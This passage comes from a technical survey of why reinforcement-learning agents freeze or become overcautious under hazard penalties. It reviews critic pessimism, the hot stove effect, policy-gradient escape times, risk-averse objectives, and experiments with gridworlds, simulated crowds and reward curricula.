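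One simple remedy is to reinitialise some or all of the network from time to time while keeping the replay buffer. On a set of simulated movement tasks, resets raised the typical score of one standard method from 501 to 656 and of another from 569 to 762. They helped most when the agent made many updates per step. In one task with rare rewards, an agent without resets learned nothing, even though about 2 per cent of its recorded attempts had reached the goal. With resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy.

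None of these experiments involved a hazard penalty, but Mani and colleagues argue that severe penalties early in training have a disproportionate effect on the policy and make the agent overestimate the risk. That is plausible, since a penalty of 10 produces far larger updates than a reward of 1. However, the low values in their gridworld could equally come from a network that spreads penalties to similar cells, even if early data had no special weight. Nikishin and colleagues' swap would help to separate these explanations by giving a frozen agent's recorded experience to a fresh network. If the fresh network starts to cross, the problem was in the old network; otherwise, the record may contain too few crossings.

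### Taking the lower of two critics

Some of the pessimism is deliberate. Suppose several actions are all worth 0 and a critic's estimates are off by random amounts. The highest estimate will then usually be above 0, and a method that keeps picking the highest will overrate its prospects. Fujimoto and colleagues countered this by training two critics and learning from the lower one:

y = r + γ · min(Q₁, Q₂)

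Here y is the target value for both critics. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) describes this as the most widely used remedy for overestimation.

Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may make estimates too low. They prefer this to estimates that are too high, because the agent avoids actions it underrates, so the error does not spread through its policy. At a hazard, though, this avoidance keeps the agent from learning to act. They also observe that the rule favours states whose value the critics can estimate with little variance, which they say makes updates safer. Waiting at the edge always returns 0, so it has no variance, while attempts return either +1 or −10.

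In the crossing example, crossing is worth 0.78 for a robot that falls in 2 per cent of its attempts, but the results of single attempts have a standard deviation of 1.54. If two critics had independent, bell-shaped errors of that size, the lower of their estimates would on average be 0.56 standard deviations below the truth, or about −0.09, so the robot would wait even though neither critic is biased. With ten times as much data behind each critic, the errors would shrink to about 0.49 and the lower estimate would average about 0.5. This kind of pessimism therefore fades as long as the agent keeps gathering experience.

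In practice, critics are not independent, because they learn from the same replay buffer and targets. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) includes a derivation in which the underestimation disappears when the two critics' errors are highly correlated. If an early fall has misled both critics in the same way, taking the lower estimate adds little underestimation, but the second critic also gives no protection against the error they share.

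Designers can also set the degree of pessimism directly by estimating value as the critics' average minus β times their spread. With two critics, β = 1 gives the lower estimate. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) briefly argues that too much pessimism can reverse the ranking of two actions and suppress the one that needs exploring. In the crossing example, an average of 0.78 and a spread of 0.5 would put crossing below waiting once β exceeds 1.56. *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) reports that, on Atari video games, learning from the lower critic led to underestimated values and could hurt performance. It adds that the resulting pessimistic exploration is a particular problem when rewards are rare. Without the lower-critic rule, however, the estimates were too high.

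### Critics that estimate cost

Constrained methods usually train a separate critic for the hazard cost, and for this critic pessimism means overestimating the cost. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses the highest estimate from four cost critics, which makes it conservative wherever their estimates differ. The estimates tend to differ most for places the agent has rarely visited, which for a frozen robot means everything beyond the edge where it stopped.

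In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) studied agents in a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route had a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard was present, and the long route always had a cost of 4. The agent had to keep its cost under 5 even in the worst 5 per cent of episodes, so the long route was the correct choice. A standard risk-averse method learned the long route in only six of ten training runs when a guard was present in 15 per cent of episodes, and in only three of ten when a guard was present in 10 per cent. Agents could get stuck taking neither route.

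McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the long route's cost. An error of just over 1 would have ruled that route out, but they inferred the error from the behaviour and did not report measuring it. When they steered the agent towards actions that might have high reward and low cost, given the critics' uncertainty, the success rates rose to 100 and 80 per cent. This shows that the long route was learnable, but not whether the original agents had overestimated its cost or had hardly ever found it.

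Researchers who have measured cost critics have often found the opposite error, underestimated cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested two well-known constrained methods and found that both consistently and significantly underestimated cost during training. A method that keeps choosing the lowest of several noisy cost estimates tends to choose one that is too low, just as choosing the highest of several noisy reward estimates tends to overrate reward. Because underestimated cost generally encourages exploration and overestimated cost discourages it, as Gao and colleagues note, their agents were more likely to be reckless than to freeze.

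Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, also found that agents underestimated costs early in training on navigation tasks where costs were rare, and so exceeded their cost limits. We therefore can't assume that a safe learning method starts out too pessimistic. As training went on, the error of their own method approached zero, while they describe the comparison methods as either over-conservative or unstable. However, these tasks had separate cost critics and allowed a cost of 10 per episode, which is gentler than subtracting one large penalty from the reward.

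Li and colleagues also ran a driving experiment, which suggests that the critic isn't to blame for every cautious agent. They trained cars with a cost limit close to zero and counted how many of 2,000 test episodes ran out of time. In an overtaking task, a car that explored in McCarthy and colleagues' optimistic way timed out 887 times and collided 97 times. A car with the same type of critic, but with a rule for resolving conflicts between reward and cost during exploration, never timed out and collided 99 times. The difference must come from how the cars explored or from chance, since each car was trained only once. The optimistic strategy produced the most hesitant car in this experiment, even though it had freed agents in the maze.

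### Checking the critic against real returns

Comparing the critic's predictions with what the same checkpoint earns from the same states shows whether a low estimate is correct. Fujimoto and colleagues did this for two simulated walking robots. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared that average with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy from recorded states. Gao and colleagues also used 1,000 episodes to find the true costs.

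A frozen agent needs a modified version of this test. If the agent starts at the edge of the gap, it waits and earns 0, so a critic that predicts 0 for waiting looks accurate. The estimate in doubt is the one for crossing, so the experimenter has to force the agent to attempt it. Forcing only the first step may not be enough, because the policy might then turn back, and the critic's prediction allows for that. The experimenter can also start episodes from the middle of the crossing to see what happens there.

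| Critic's estimate for crossing | Average return from forced attempts | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| −2.3 | About −2.3 | The estimate is right: the robot falls too often for crossing to pay |
| −1.0 | About +0.78 | The estimate is too low: the robot could already cross profitably |
| +0.5 | About −2.3 | The estimate is too high: the critic gives the robot no reason to wait |

About a hundred forced attempts should be enough to tell the first two rows apart, since the average would have a standard error of about 0.5 for the beginner and 0.15 for the skilled robot. Ten attempts would be too few. A robot that falls 10 per cent of the time should still wait, but it has a 35 per cent chance of getting through all ten without a fall.

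The test also has to match what the critic was trained to predict, including the discount factor and the penalty weight at that checkpoint. It has to keep the random actions too. In cliff walking, an agent trained with SARSA will do better at the edge without them than its critic predicts, so a correct estimate will look wrong. The choice of states also matters, because an average over the whole replay buffer can obscure a large error at the edge of the gap if the buffer contains thousands of accurate estimates for flat ground.

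## How caution cuts off the experience that would correct it

If the critic underrates crossing the gap, the robot stops trying to cross, even though new attempts would soon correct the estimate. When the estimate is too high, the robot keeps trying until enough falls bring it down. This asymmetry is called the hot stove effect. A cat that has burnt itself on a hot stove also avoids cold ones, so it never learns that they are harmless.

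### Bad luck lasts longer than good luck

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argued that the effect could explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk. A learner that repeats whatever has worked so far becomes biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even if it has no inherent aversion to risk.

Suppose a robot judges crossing by the plain average of its past attempts and stops for good when that average drops below 0, the value of waiting. With a penalty weight of 10, a skilled robot that falls in 2 per cent of its attempts should keep crossing, but a fall anywhere in the first ten attempts takes its average below 0. About 18 per cent of such robots fall that early and stop. A beginner that falls in 30 per cent of its attempts may overrate crossing if its first attempts succeed, but 97 per cent of such beginners fall within ten attempts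 and rightly stop. Before long, nearly all the robots that still misjudge crossing are too cautious.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even if a bad start only makes the learner try an option less often. In one example, payoffs vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up with a negative one. This happens because ten more tries bring an initial average of +1 down to an expected 1/6, while one more try brings an initial average of −1 up to only −2/3. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but it is larger when payoffs vary more, as they do at the gap.

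Better statistics only partly solve the problem. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior belief and weighs each new result against the evidence it already has. Denrell showed that the beliefs of many such learners are correct on average. But if payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, more than half of the learners end up with beliefs below that average.

An agent that sometimes acts at random will eventually correct its mistake, but this can take a long time. In *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, Haupt and Narayanan (2026) studied ε-greedy, a method that usually takes the action with the best average so far and otherwise picks one at random. They proved that when a fixed payoff and a variable one have the same mean, the method ends up choosing the fixed payoff almost every time, even though nobody programmed it to avoid risk. In a simulation where the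 safe action was worse than the risky one, it still chose the safe action more than half the time after 1,000 steps. By default, the share of random actions in their simulations fell as 1/t, which allows only about seven random actions in the first 1,000 steps.

A lower learning rate gives some protection, but Denrell and March point out that it also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad, which for the robot means more falls.

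### How long an escape takes

Many agents adjust the probabilities of their actions directly instead of always taking the action with the highest estimate. Such an agent never stops trying altogether, so we can calculate how long it needs to recover. Let a be the probability that the robot tries to cross, written as

a = σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ)

where v is a number that training adjusts. Let A be how much more trying is worth than waiting, which is 0.78 for the skilled robot. The expected reward is aA. Gradient ascent, which changes v in proportion to its effect on the expected reward, gives

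dv/dt = A a(1 − a)

Because a change in v changes a by a(1 − a) times as much, the attempt rate grows as

da/dt = A a²(1 − a)²

For a small a, the speed is roughly proportional to a squared. One factor of a appears because the robot gets reward to learn from only when it tries. The other appears because the curve σ is nearly flat at its lower end, so a given change in v has less effect on a small probability. A robot that tries in 1 per cent of episodes improves about 80 times more slowly than one that tries in 10 per cent.

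Starting from an attempt rate a₀, the time to reach one half is

T = (1/A) [1/a₀ − 1/(1 − a₀) + 2 ln((1 − a₀)/a₀)]

The term 1/a₀ soon dominates, so a robot that tries a tenth as often takes roughly ten times as long. If every training episode included an attempt, the factor a would drop out of dv/dt and the time would grow only logarithmically with 1/a₀.

| Attempt rate at the start | Time to reach 50%, learning from its own choices | Time to reach 50% if every episode contains an attempt |
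|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 4 |
| 1% | 139 | 7 |
| 0.1% | about 1,300 | 10 |
| 0.01% | about 12,800 | 13 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 updates, so a robot that starts with a 1 per cent chance of acting needs about 14,000 updates to learn to act, and one that starts at 0.1 per cent needs about 130,000. In both cases, the training curve would look flat for most of that time. A language model that has almost stopped answering questions has the same problem.

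*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes a three-action experiment that shows how much the initial policy matters. A policy that began by choosing the best action 5 per cent of the time and the second-best 1 per cent was close to optimal after 100 iterations. When the two probabilities were swapped, the policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. For a skilled robot at the gap, waiting is the second-best action, better than a clumsy attempt but worse than a good one.

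The calculation assumes that A is already positive. For the beginner, A is −2.3, and under the same equation the attempt rate falls from one half to 1 per cent in 47 units of time and to 0.1 per cent in 440. If practice on easier ground then makes the robot skilled enough to raise A to +0.78, the attempt rate takes about three times as long (2.3/0.78) to return to one half as it took to fall.

A robot that can only practise at the gap is worse off. With one episode per update, the decline to 1 per cent takes about 4,700 episodes and includes about 240 attempts. The next 39,000 episodes include only about 100 more. If the robot needs 1,000 attempts to bring its failure rate down to break-even, as in the earlier example, it is still far short. (These figures hold the failure rate at 30 per cent. A robot that improved along the way would decline more slowly.)

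*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) analyses an extreme case built from a chain of states. In the later states, the agent's preference for the best action keeps dropping until learning in an earlier state has passed a threshold. By then the preference is so low that it takes a long time to recover.

### Plateaus without a penalty

In *Ray Interference* (2019), Schaul, Borsa and colleagues found that poor performance can slow learning even without hazards. They trained a small model to choose the correct action in each of two situations. If J is the probability of the correct action in one situation, the learning signal for that situation is proportional to J(1 − J). In supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answer, the signal is proportional to 1 − J. An agent that almost never acts correctly therefore gets almost no signal from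 its own experience, but would get the strongest signal from a teacher.

The two situations also shared a weight, so progress in one could undo progress in the other. In many runs, the model mastered one situation while getting worse at the other, then plateaued for a long time before learning that one too. The plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own parameters or when the data came from random actions. With eight situations, the model typically learned the later ones one at a time, and the plateaus grew exponentially longer.

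A walking robot might have the same problem if one network controls its steps both on flat ground and across gaps. As it gets better on flat ground, the shared weights could make it worse at crossing gaps, and then it would rarely cross well enough to learn. However, the rewards in these experiments were only 0 or 1, so a flat training curve alone is not evidence of caution. Schaul and colleagues suggest changing the network or fixing the data it learns from. If the plateau then disappears, this interference was probably the cause.

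### Blindness to success

Some agents gather plenty of successes but never learn from them. This can happen when a designer who cares most about bad outcomes trains the agent to maximise its average return over the worst few per cent of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this failure "blindness to success".

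The demonstration used a maze with a short and a long path to a target worth 16 points. The agent loses 1 point for each step, up to a total of 32. In 20 per cent of episodes, a guard on the short path takes an average of 32 points from the agent. The short path gives a higher average score, but the agent has to maximise its average over the worst 5 per cent of episodes, and the long path is better by that measure.

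Early in training, a standard method for this objective reached the target by the short path in about 70 per cent of episodes and by the long path in about 10 per cent. As it learned to avoid the guard, the long path's share rose to as much as 50 per cent. None of those successes was among the worst 5 per cent of episodes, so the method discarded them all. After about ten updates, the worst episodes in most batches were those where the agent reached neither the guard nor the target. They all scored exactly −32, which gave the method no direction in which to improve. The trained agent scored −32 in tests, both on average and in the worst 5 per cent of episodes. More exploration would not have helped, because up to half of the training episodes were already successful.

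Greenberg and colleagues also proved that escape is very unlikely once too many episodes share the lowest return. Let α be the share of episodes that the objective counts, β the larger share that have the same lowest return, and N the number of episodes per update. The probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 5 per cent, β = 25 per cent and N = 400, this probability is below one in ten million, even over a million updates. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because a success enters the update only when a batch has unusually few of the lowest returns.

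Their remedy has two parts. Training counts all episodes at first, then gradually narrows to the worst 5 per cent over the first 80 per cent of the run. Meanwhile, a sampler makes guards that reduce the score appear more often, so that the agent does not just learn the short path. With both parts, the agent took the long path and scored 2 on average and −7 in the worst 5 per cent of episodes. A method that maximised the plain average scored 4 and −63 on the same measures. Neither part worked alone. Narrowing without the sampler produced an agent that preferred the short path, and the sampler without narrowing left the agent unable to learn from its successes. The remedy requires control over the training conditions, which is easier to have in a simulator than on a road.

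This explanation applies only to agents trained on their worst outcomes, because an ordinary hazard penalty does not discard successes in this way. Discarding successes can make an agent that prefers safety stop acting permanently, even when it has already found a safe way to do the task many times.

### When early caution is reasonable

An agent facing an unknown danger may be right to start cautiously. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and colleagues) models an experiment in which 26 mice could explore a new, harmless object in a familiar arena. All began by approaching it nose first, with their tails kept well back. Twelve "brave" mice later approached it confidently and then lost some interest, five "intermediate" mice became confident and kept visiting, and nine "timid" mice never became confident.

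In the model, a mouse believes that a predator may detect it near the object, and that the risk grows with the length of the visit. Each visit without an attack lowers its estimate of the risk. The mouse also has a store of curiosity that runs down during visits and recovers between them. The behavior of the brave mice fit a flexible belief, which a few safe visits could change. The behavior of the timid mice fit a belief that the risk rises steeply with the length of the visit, and experience hardly changed this belief.

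Suppose two robots both start with an estimate that they fall in 30 per cent of attempts to cross the gap. The first gives this estimate the weight of 2 past attempts, and the second gives it the weight of 100. After ten crossings without a fall, the first robot's estimate is 5 per cent and the second's is still 27 per cent. With a penalty weight of 10, the first robot needs only 5 safe crossings before trying looks worthwhile, while the second needs more than 230.

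A timid mouse in the model makes only short visits, so it learns little about longer ones, and its curiosity fades before its belief has changed much. Shen and colleagues call this self-censoring. Their model predicts that even timid mice would eventually become confident, because no predator ever appears, though this could take a very long time. Forcing them to spend time near the object should speed up the process. The experiment ended too early to test the main prediction.

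The researchers could not tell from the data whether timid mice had pessimistic beliefs or a strong aversion to bad outcomes. Either could produce much the same behaviour, but a pessimistic belief fades with evidence and risk aversion does not. Engineers can more easily tell the two apart because they know which objective they gave the agent and can test its critic. The case for early caution is also weaker in a simulator. A mouse that misjudges a predator may die, but a simulated robot that falls only loses λ in reward and starts a new episode. A physical robot that a fall could destroy is more like the mouse.

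### What can end the phase

Random actions keep some experience coming in. Schaul and colleagues calculated that, if 10 per cent of actions are random, the learning signal no longer vanishes when performance reaches zero. Random actions help most if the robot can still cross once it has started, because a single random step onto the beam can lead to a proper attempt. They are nearly useless if the robot needs 20 correct steps in a row and has a 10 per cent chance of taking each one, since it would cross about once in 10²⁰ episodes.

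An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its choices unpredictable. If the bonus has weight τ, the best attempt rate is σ(A/τ) instead of 0 or 1. At τ = 0.5, the beginner's attempt rate settles at 1 per cent instead of falling for as long as the phase lasts. Once A has risen to +0.78, the robot's attempt rate returns to one half in about 46 units of time instead of 139, because the bonus also pushes it towards trying. However, the skilled robot then attempts only 83 per cent of crossings unless the designer lowers τ later in training.

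Optimism means raising the estimates of actions that the agent has rarely tried. Haupt and Narayanan add the bonus

ρ√(ln t / N)

where t is the number of steps so far and N is the number of times the agent has tried the action. They proved that a large enough ρ removes the bias against variable payoffs. How large it has to be depends on the penalty. They used ρ = 2 successfully with payoffs between −1 and 1, but a robot whose only attempt brought −10 would need about 70 billion steps before that bonus made up for the fall. With ρ = 20, it would try again almost at once.

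*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) adapts optimism to agents that try to make their worst outcomes as good as possible. For each action, the method shifts some of the estimated probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one, and shifts less as the agent gains experience with that action. In simulations of machine replacement and of treatment for diabetes and HIV, it learned good policies substantially faster than simpler ways of exploring. The paper recommends the method where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic, because an optimistic agent has to experience some of them to learn. Optimism can also fail, as it did with the hesitant car in the overtaking task.

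Designers can also start some episodes partway across the gap or on the far side. The robot then practises without first having to choose to cross, and bootstrapping can carry the higher value estimates back towards the edge. This works only if the new starting points provide the missing experience. If most falls happen on the first step, a robot that always starts beyond that step doesn't learn to avoid them.

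### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different responses to these changes, so an experimenter can test them by making one change at a time to copies of the same frozen checkpoint. Refitting the critic means training a new one on the experience already recorded. More than one explanation can apply to the same robot, because a lack of attempts can also keep an estimate too low.

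The test runs have to be long enough to show a recovery. If a beginner robot has an attempt rate of 1 per cent and the penalty weight drops from 10 to 1, trying becomes worth +0.40, but the attempt rate still takes about 270 units of time to reach one half. The experimenter should also continue one copy unchanged, in case it recovers without help.

| Why the robot waits | Only refit the critic | Only add exploration | Only lower the penalty | Only start past the hazard |
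|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting scores better at its current skill | It still waits | Attempts rise and returns fall at first; recovery lasts only if practice brings failures below break-even | It begins to try once the break-even rate exceeds its failure rate (at 30% falls, when λ is below 2.3) | It can finish from there but still waits at the edge, unless the practice makes it fall less |
| Its value estimates are too low | It begins to cross, if the record contains enough successes | Returns rise from the first attempts and the estimates recover | Little changes unless the designer also rescores the recorded falls | Estimates past the edge rise and may spread back to it |
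| It has stopped gathering experience | It still waits, because the record contains too few crossings | It recovers, slowly at first and then quickly | Little changes: cutting λ from 10 to 1 shortens the skilled robot's escape from 1% only from 139 to 113 units | It recovers if the missing experience lies past the hazard |

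## Controlled experiments in gridworlds and simulators

In simulators, researchers have compared whole training runs that differ in one setting, such as the size of the penalty or what the agent can observe, more often than they have changed copies of one frozen checkpoint. Comparing runs can show what causes freezing to start, but it provides weaker evidence about why freezing persists.

### Dithering beside the water

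The Island Navigation experiment by Mani and colleagues closely resembles the robot at the gap. For each episode, they randomly chose one of four layouts with different start, goal and water positions, so that the agent could not memorise a route. The agent saw an image of the whole grid. Entering the water brought a heavy penalty and ended the episode, and only the goal brought a reward. An agent that moved back and forth until the 100-step limit therefore scored 0, the same as the robot that waits.

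They trained two agents with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. One saw only the image, and the other also received its distance from the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. Both explored at first, but the image-only agent came to give every cell a low value and began to dither, as described earlier. The agent that received the distance gave low values to cells next to the water and high values to cells three steps away. It kept exploring and learned an optimal policy.

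Both agents had the same reward, so dithering was not the best policy available. The grid is also deterministic, which lets a skilled agent avoid the penalty entirely. The plain agent was therefore stuck in at best a local optimum, and it never recovered during training.

The reason the agent stayed there is harder to identify. Knowing the distance to the water improves the value estimates, better estimates encourage exploration, and exploration brings in experience that improves the estimates further. The comparison changes all of these at once. The low values for safe cells fit Mani and colleagues' account of early penalties, but nobody checked the estimates by forcing the agent to head for the goal and comparing the results. A low value may have been correct for an agent that hardly ever found the goal.

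The plain agent may also have had trouble telling from the image which cells were close to water. One could test this by training a new network, without the distance as an input, on everything the informed agent recorded. If the new network learned the task, the plain agent had probably lacked experience. If it gave low values to every cell, the plain agent more likely had trouble telling the cells apart.

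### Fresh networks and tighter limits

If early failures have a lasting effect on the network, a problem known as primacy bias, reinitialising it should help. Mani and colleagues tried this with DQN. The agent failed significantly more often during training, as expected, because a fresh network has not yet learned to avoid the water. Its performance did not improve much under the same penalty, which suggests that primacy bias is not the full explanation. However, resets that come too often can also leave a network too little time to learn. Mani and colleagues conclude that resets are too dangerous where failures do real harm.

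In their experiment with the pen-turning hand, they changed the cost limit instead. They trained the hand with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the policy within the limit at every update. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but became more conservative, and at 0.01 it stayed still. A limit of 0 also prevented learning, both for the hand and for three simulated walking robots meant to run without falling.

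This is evidence for the first explanation, that inaction scores better at the agent's current skill. Only the failure limit changed, and keeping still is the easiest way for an unskilled hand to meet a strict limit. But the experiment does not show that the hand was overcautious at 0.01. Showing that would require a hand that can turn the pen and drops it in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes. If training cannot produce one, keeping still is the best policy within the limit.

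### A learned estimate of the distance to danger

Outside a gridworld, a designer usually cannot tell the agent exactly how far it is from danger. Mani and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict that distance. After each episode, they labelled every state the agent had visited with the number of steps from there to failure. If there was no failure, the label was a fixed maximum of 40 or 80 steps, depending on the task. The network learned the probabilities of different distances, and the agent received these probabilities along with its usual observations.

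They added the network to four constrained methods: CPO; TRPO-PID, which adjusts a multiplier; SauteRL, which lets the agent observe how much of its cost allowance remains; and CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. The table gives averages over five training runs for the pen task and a driving task, first without the network and then with it.

| Method | Pen: return | Pen: drops during training | Driving: success rate | Driving: total cost |
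|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 → 7,176 | 6,667 → 4,797 | 9% → 47% | 2,715 → 1,997 |
| TRPO-PID | 4,809 → 5,963 | 6,629 → 5,311 | 8% → 12% | 2,471 → 2,001 |
| SauteRL | 3,831 → 4,094 | 9,100 → 6,316 | 8% → 15% | 10,170 → 8,682 |
| CRPO | 7,893 → 8,800 | 5,752 → 4,626 | 22% → 53% | 2,966 → 2,889 |

In one further task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and in another it had to press buttons in the right order. With CPO, the added network raised the return from 6.25 to 11.63 in the first task and from 0.91 to 2.21 in the second. Average performance rose and average cost fell in all 16 combinations of method and task. However, results varied widely between runs. For instance, the 47 per cent success rate in driving has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

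It is less clear that the gains came from reducing overcaution. An agent that froze early would have had few failures, but the plain agents had more failures than the informed ones. They may have been unskilled rather than overcautious, or they may have failed many times before becoming overcautious. Totals for a whole training run cannot distinguish these cases, but attempt rates at successive checkpoints could.

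Another comparison tested which kind of information helps. Telling a CPO agent how likely it was to fail under its current policy made no difference, because its cost critic already estimates this. Distances learned only from the current policy's experience helped somewhat, and distances learned from many past policies helped most. Mani and colleagues attribute this to older experience covering more of the environment and to predictions based on it fluctuating less as the policy changes. The first reason fits the explanation that frozen agents lack experience, since old records describe places the agent no longer visits. The benefit might not last, because the store of past experience discards its oldest entries when full, so an agent that dithered for long enough would lose its record of everything else.

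### Collision penalties in a crowd

In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) varied the collision penalty for simulated pedestrians. The pedestrians shared one policy network, but each acted on its own observations. In the main experiments, a pedestrian earned 10 points for reaching its goal and 1 point per metre of progress, and lost 0.05 points for each time step it spent in a collision. Smaller reward terms encouraged a comfortable speed and an early arrival.

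Twelve pedestrians crossing a circle reliably reached their goals with a penalty of about 0.05, and navigated worse when it was lighter or heavier. A penalty can therefore be too small even if only arrival matters, because collisions knock pedestrians off course.

The researchers then placed 50 pedestrians in two corridors that cross at right angles and tried penalties of up to 20. At 20, most of the pedestrians stood still and the success rate fell. Arriving earns 10 points, so this penalty has a weight of 2 per time step. A step lasts a twelfth of a second, so a collision that lasts a full second has a weight of 24, which gives a break-even rate of 4 per cent. In a crowded junction, a beginner will collide far more often than that. This calculation assumes that the other rewards stayed the same, and it leaves out the points for progress, which would raise the break-even rate.

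By one common measure, the frozen crowd was the most efficient of all. Kwiatkowski and colleagues estimated the energy that a pedestrian uses per second and per kilogram of body mass as

E = 2.23 + 1.26v²

where v is its speed in metres per second. At 1.33 metres per second, the most efficient walking speed, this is about 4.5 joules, twice as much as for standing. If an episode lasts 200 steps, as in their simplified model, standing until the end uses about 37 joules per kilogram. Any walk of more than about 11 metres uses more. Low energy use, like low hazard cost, is therefore only meaningful alongside the success rate.

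Basing the reward on energy use would make the problem worse. An 8-metre walk uses about 27 joules per kilogram, which is less than standing for the whole episode. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the total falls to about 19 for the walk and 16 for standing, because much of the energy spent on standing comes late. Standing still then becomes the global optimum even without a collision penalty.

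With other design choices, one group of pedestrians often walked efficiently to its goal while the other group stood still. The success rate levelled off at 50 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for every pedestrian succeeding half the time, so the experimenter has to calculate attempt rates for each group separately. The waiting group also leaves the junction clear for the others, so each pedestrian's break-even calculation depends on what the rest do.

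Only the penalty differed within the sweep, so it is reasonable to attribute the freezing at a penalty of 20 to that change. This supports the first explanation but does not exclude the other two, because a heavier penalty also lowers value estimates and reduces practice. The published results cover only the end of training, so they do not show whether the pedestrians at lower penalties also froze for a while and then recovered.

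### Learning the task before the penalty

If untrained agents freeze because their attempts at the task score badly, they should do better when the penalty is added after they have learned the task. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues tested this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), using a penalty on the size of an agent's actions. This penalizes effort rather than a hazard, but an agent can likewise avoid it by doing nothing.

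The experiments used 15 simulated control tasks, each with a reward of up to 1 per step for doing the task. At the heaviest penalty weight, the agent lost up to 1 per step for large actions. One set of agents trained on the full reward from the start. The others began with the task reward alone and switched to the full reward once the critic's estimate of the policy's value had stayed high enough for long enough. The replay buffer stored both rewards, so these agents could keep learning from old experience after the switch. Each agent trained for 2 million steps, with four runs per setting.

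The difference was greatest in a task where a mechanical finger has to keep an object spinning. At the heaviest weight, agents trained with TD3, Fujimoto and colleagues' method with two critics, scored −80 when they had the full reward from the start and 561 when they learned the task first. With SAC, which includes an entropy bonus, the scores were −118 and 630.

The score of −80 is almost exactly what a frozen agent would get. TD3 adds random noise to each action, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an average size of 0.08. An agent that always chose zero would therefore lose 80 points to the noise alone over a 1,000-step episode. The score also varied by only about 1 point between runs, which would be surprising if the agent were trying to spin anything with the finger.

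Doing nothing was only a local optimum here, because the other agents scored over 600 points more under the same reward. The frozen agents did not recover in 2 million steps, while the agents that learned the task first usually needed only about 300,000 steps before they switched to the full reward.

The curriculum did not work in every task. In a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, SAC agents scored about −80 at the heaviest weight with or without the curriculum. Freitag and colleagues also warn that a successful policy can deteriorate after the switch.

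Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, developed the method further. Their agents switch when the task reward stops improving, and the penalty then rises gradually. The full reward is

r = (1 − w) · r_task + w · r_behaviour

where r_behaviour consists mostly of penalties for things like effort and jerky movement. In four tasks for simulated robot arms, with w = 0.25, the curriculum raised the average success rate from 62.1 to 97.6 per cent. For a mobile robot, averaged over three weights, it rose from 52.4 to 65.8 per cent. These figures come from three runs per setting.

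At w = 0.75, the success rate of the robot arms was close to zero with or without the curriculum. The first stage of the curriculum is the same whatever the final weight, so the agents trained with it had presumably learned the tasks before penalties were introduced, and a lack of skill can't explain why they later failed. Doing very little may have been the best policy at that weight, in which case no order of training would help for long. However, success rates do not show whether the arms stopped moving or moved too weakly to finish the tasks.

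The researchers did find one such case with the mobile robot. When the reward for reaching the goal shrank along with the other task rewards in the second stage, a policy that satisfied only the behaviour terms scored higher than one that did the task. They solved this by keeping the goal reward at full size throughout.

Both studies also left out collision penalties for the mobile robot, because preliminary tests had shown that such penalties mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policies. This finding is the most relevant to hazards, but neither study gives figures for it.

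### What the agents carried over from the first stage

Agents that start without the penalty gain both a trained network and a replay buffer containing successful attempts. To compare their effects, the 2024 study erased one or the other at the switch to the full penalty in three tasks. Erasing the network substantially reduced performance, while erasing the replay buffer made little difference. This suggests that the agents benefited from skills already stored in the network, which is consistent with the first explanation. A skilled agent can keep trying under the full penalty and will soon collect new successes.

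The 2026 study got a different result with SAC in two tasks. Erasing the network briefly disrupted training, but the agents then reached a similar final performance. The fresh network could have learned from the stored successes, which would support the third explanation. It could also have relearned the task while the penalty was still small, because the penalty in this test rose over 200,000 steps instead of all at once. Freitag and colleagues ran this test only twice per setting. A better test would erase the network and apply the full penalty immediately, with the old record rescored to match.

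The results for different switch times also suggest that skill is the explanation. Agents that switched after 250,000 steps did worse than those that switched after 500,000 or a million, but still clearly better than agents that had the penalty from the start. Once the agents had learned the task, the exact time of the switch made little difference.

### Long plateaus in a grid without hazards

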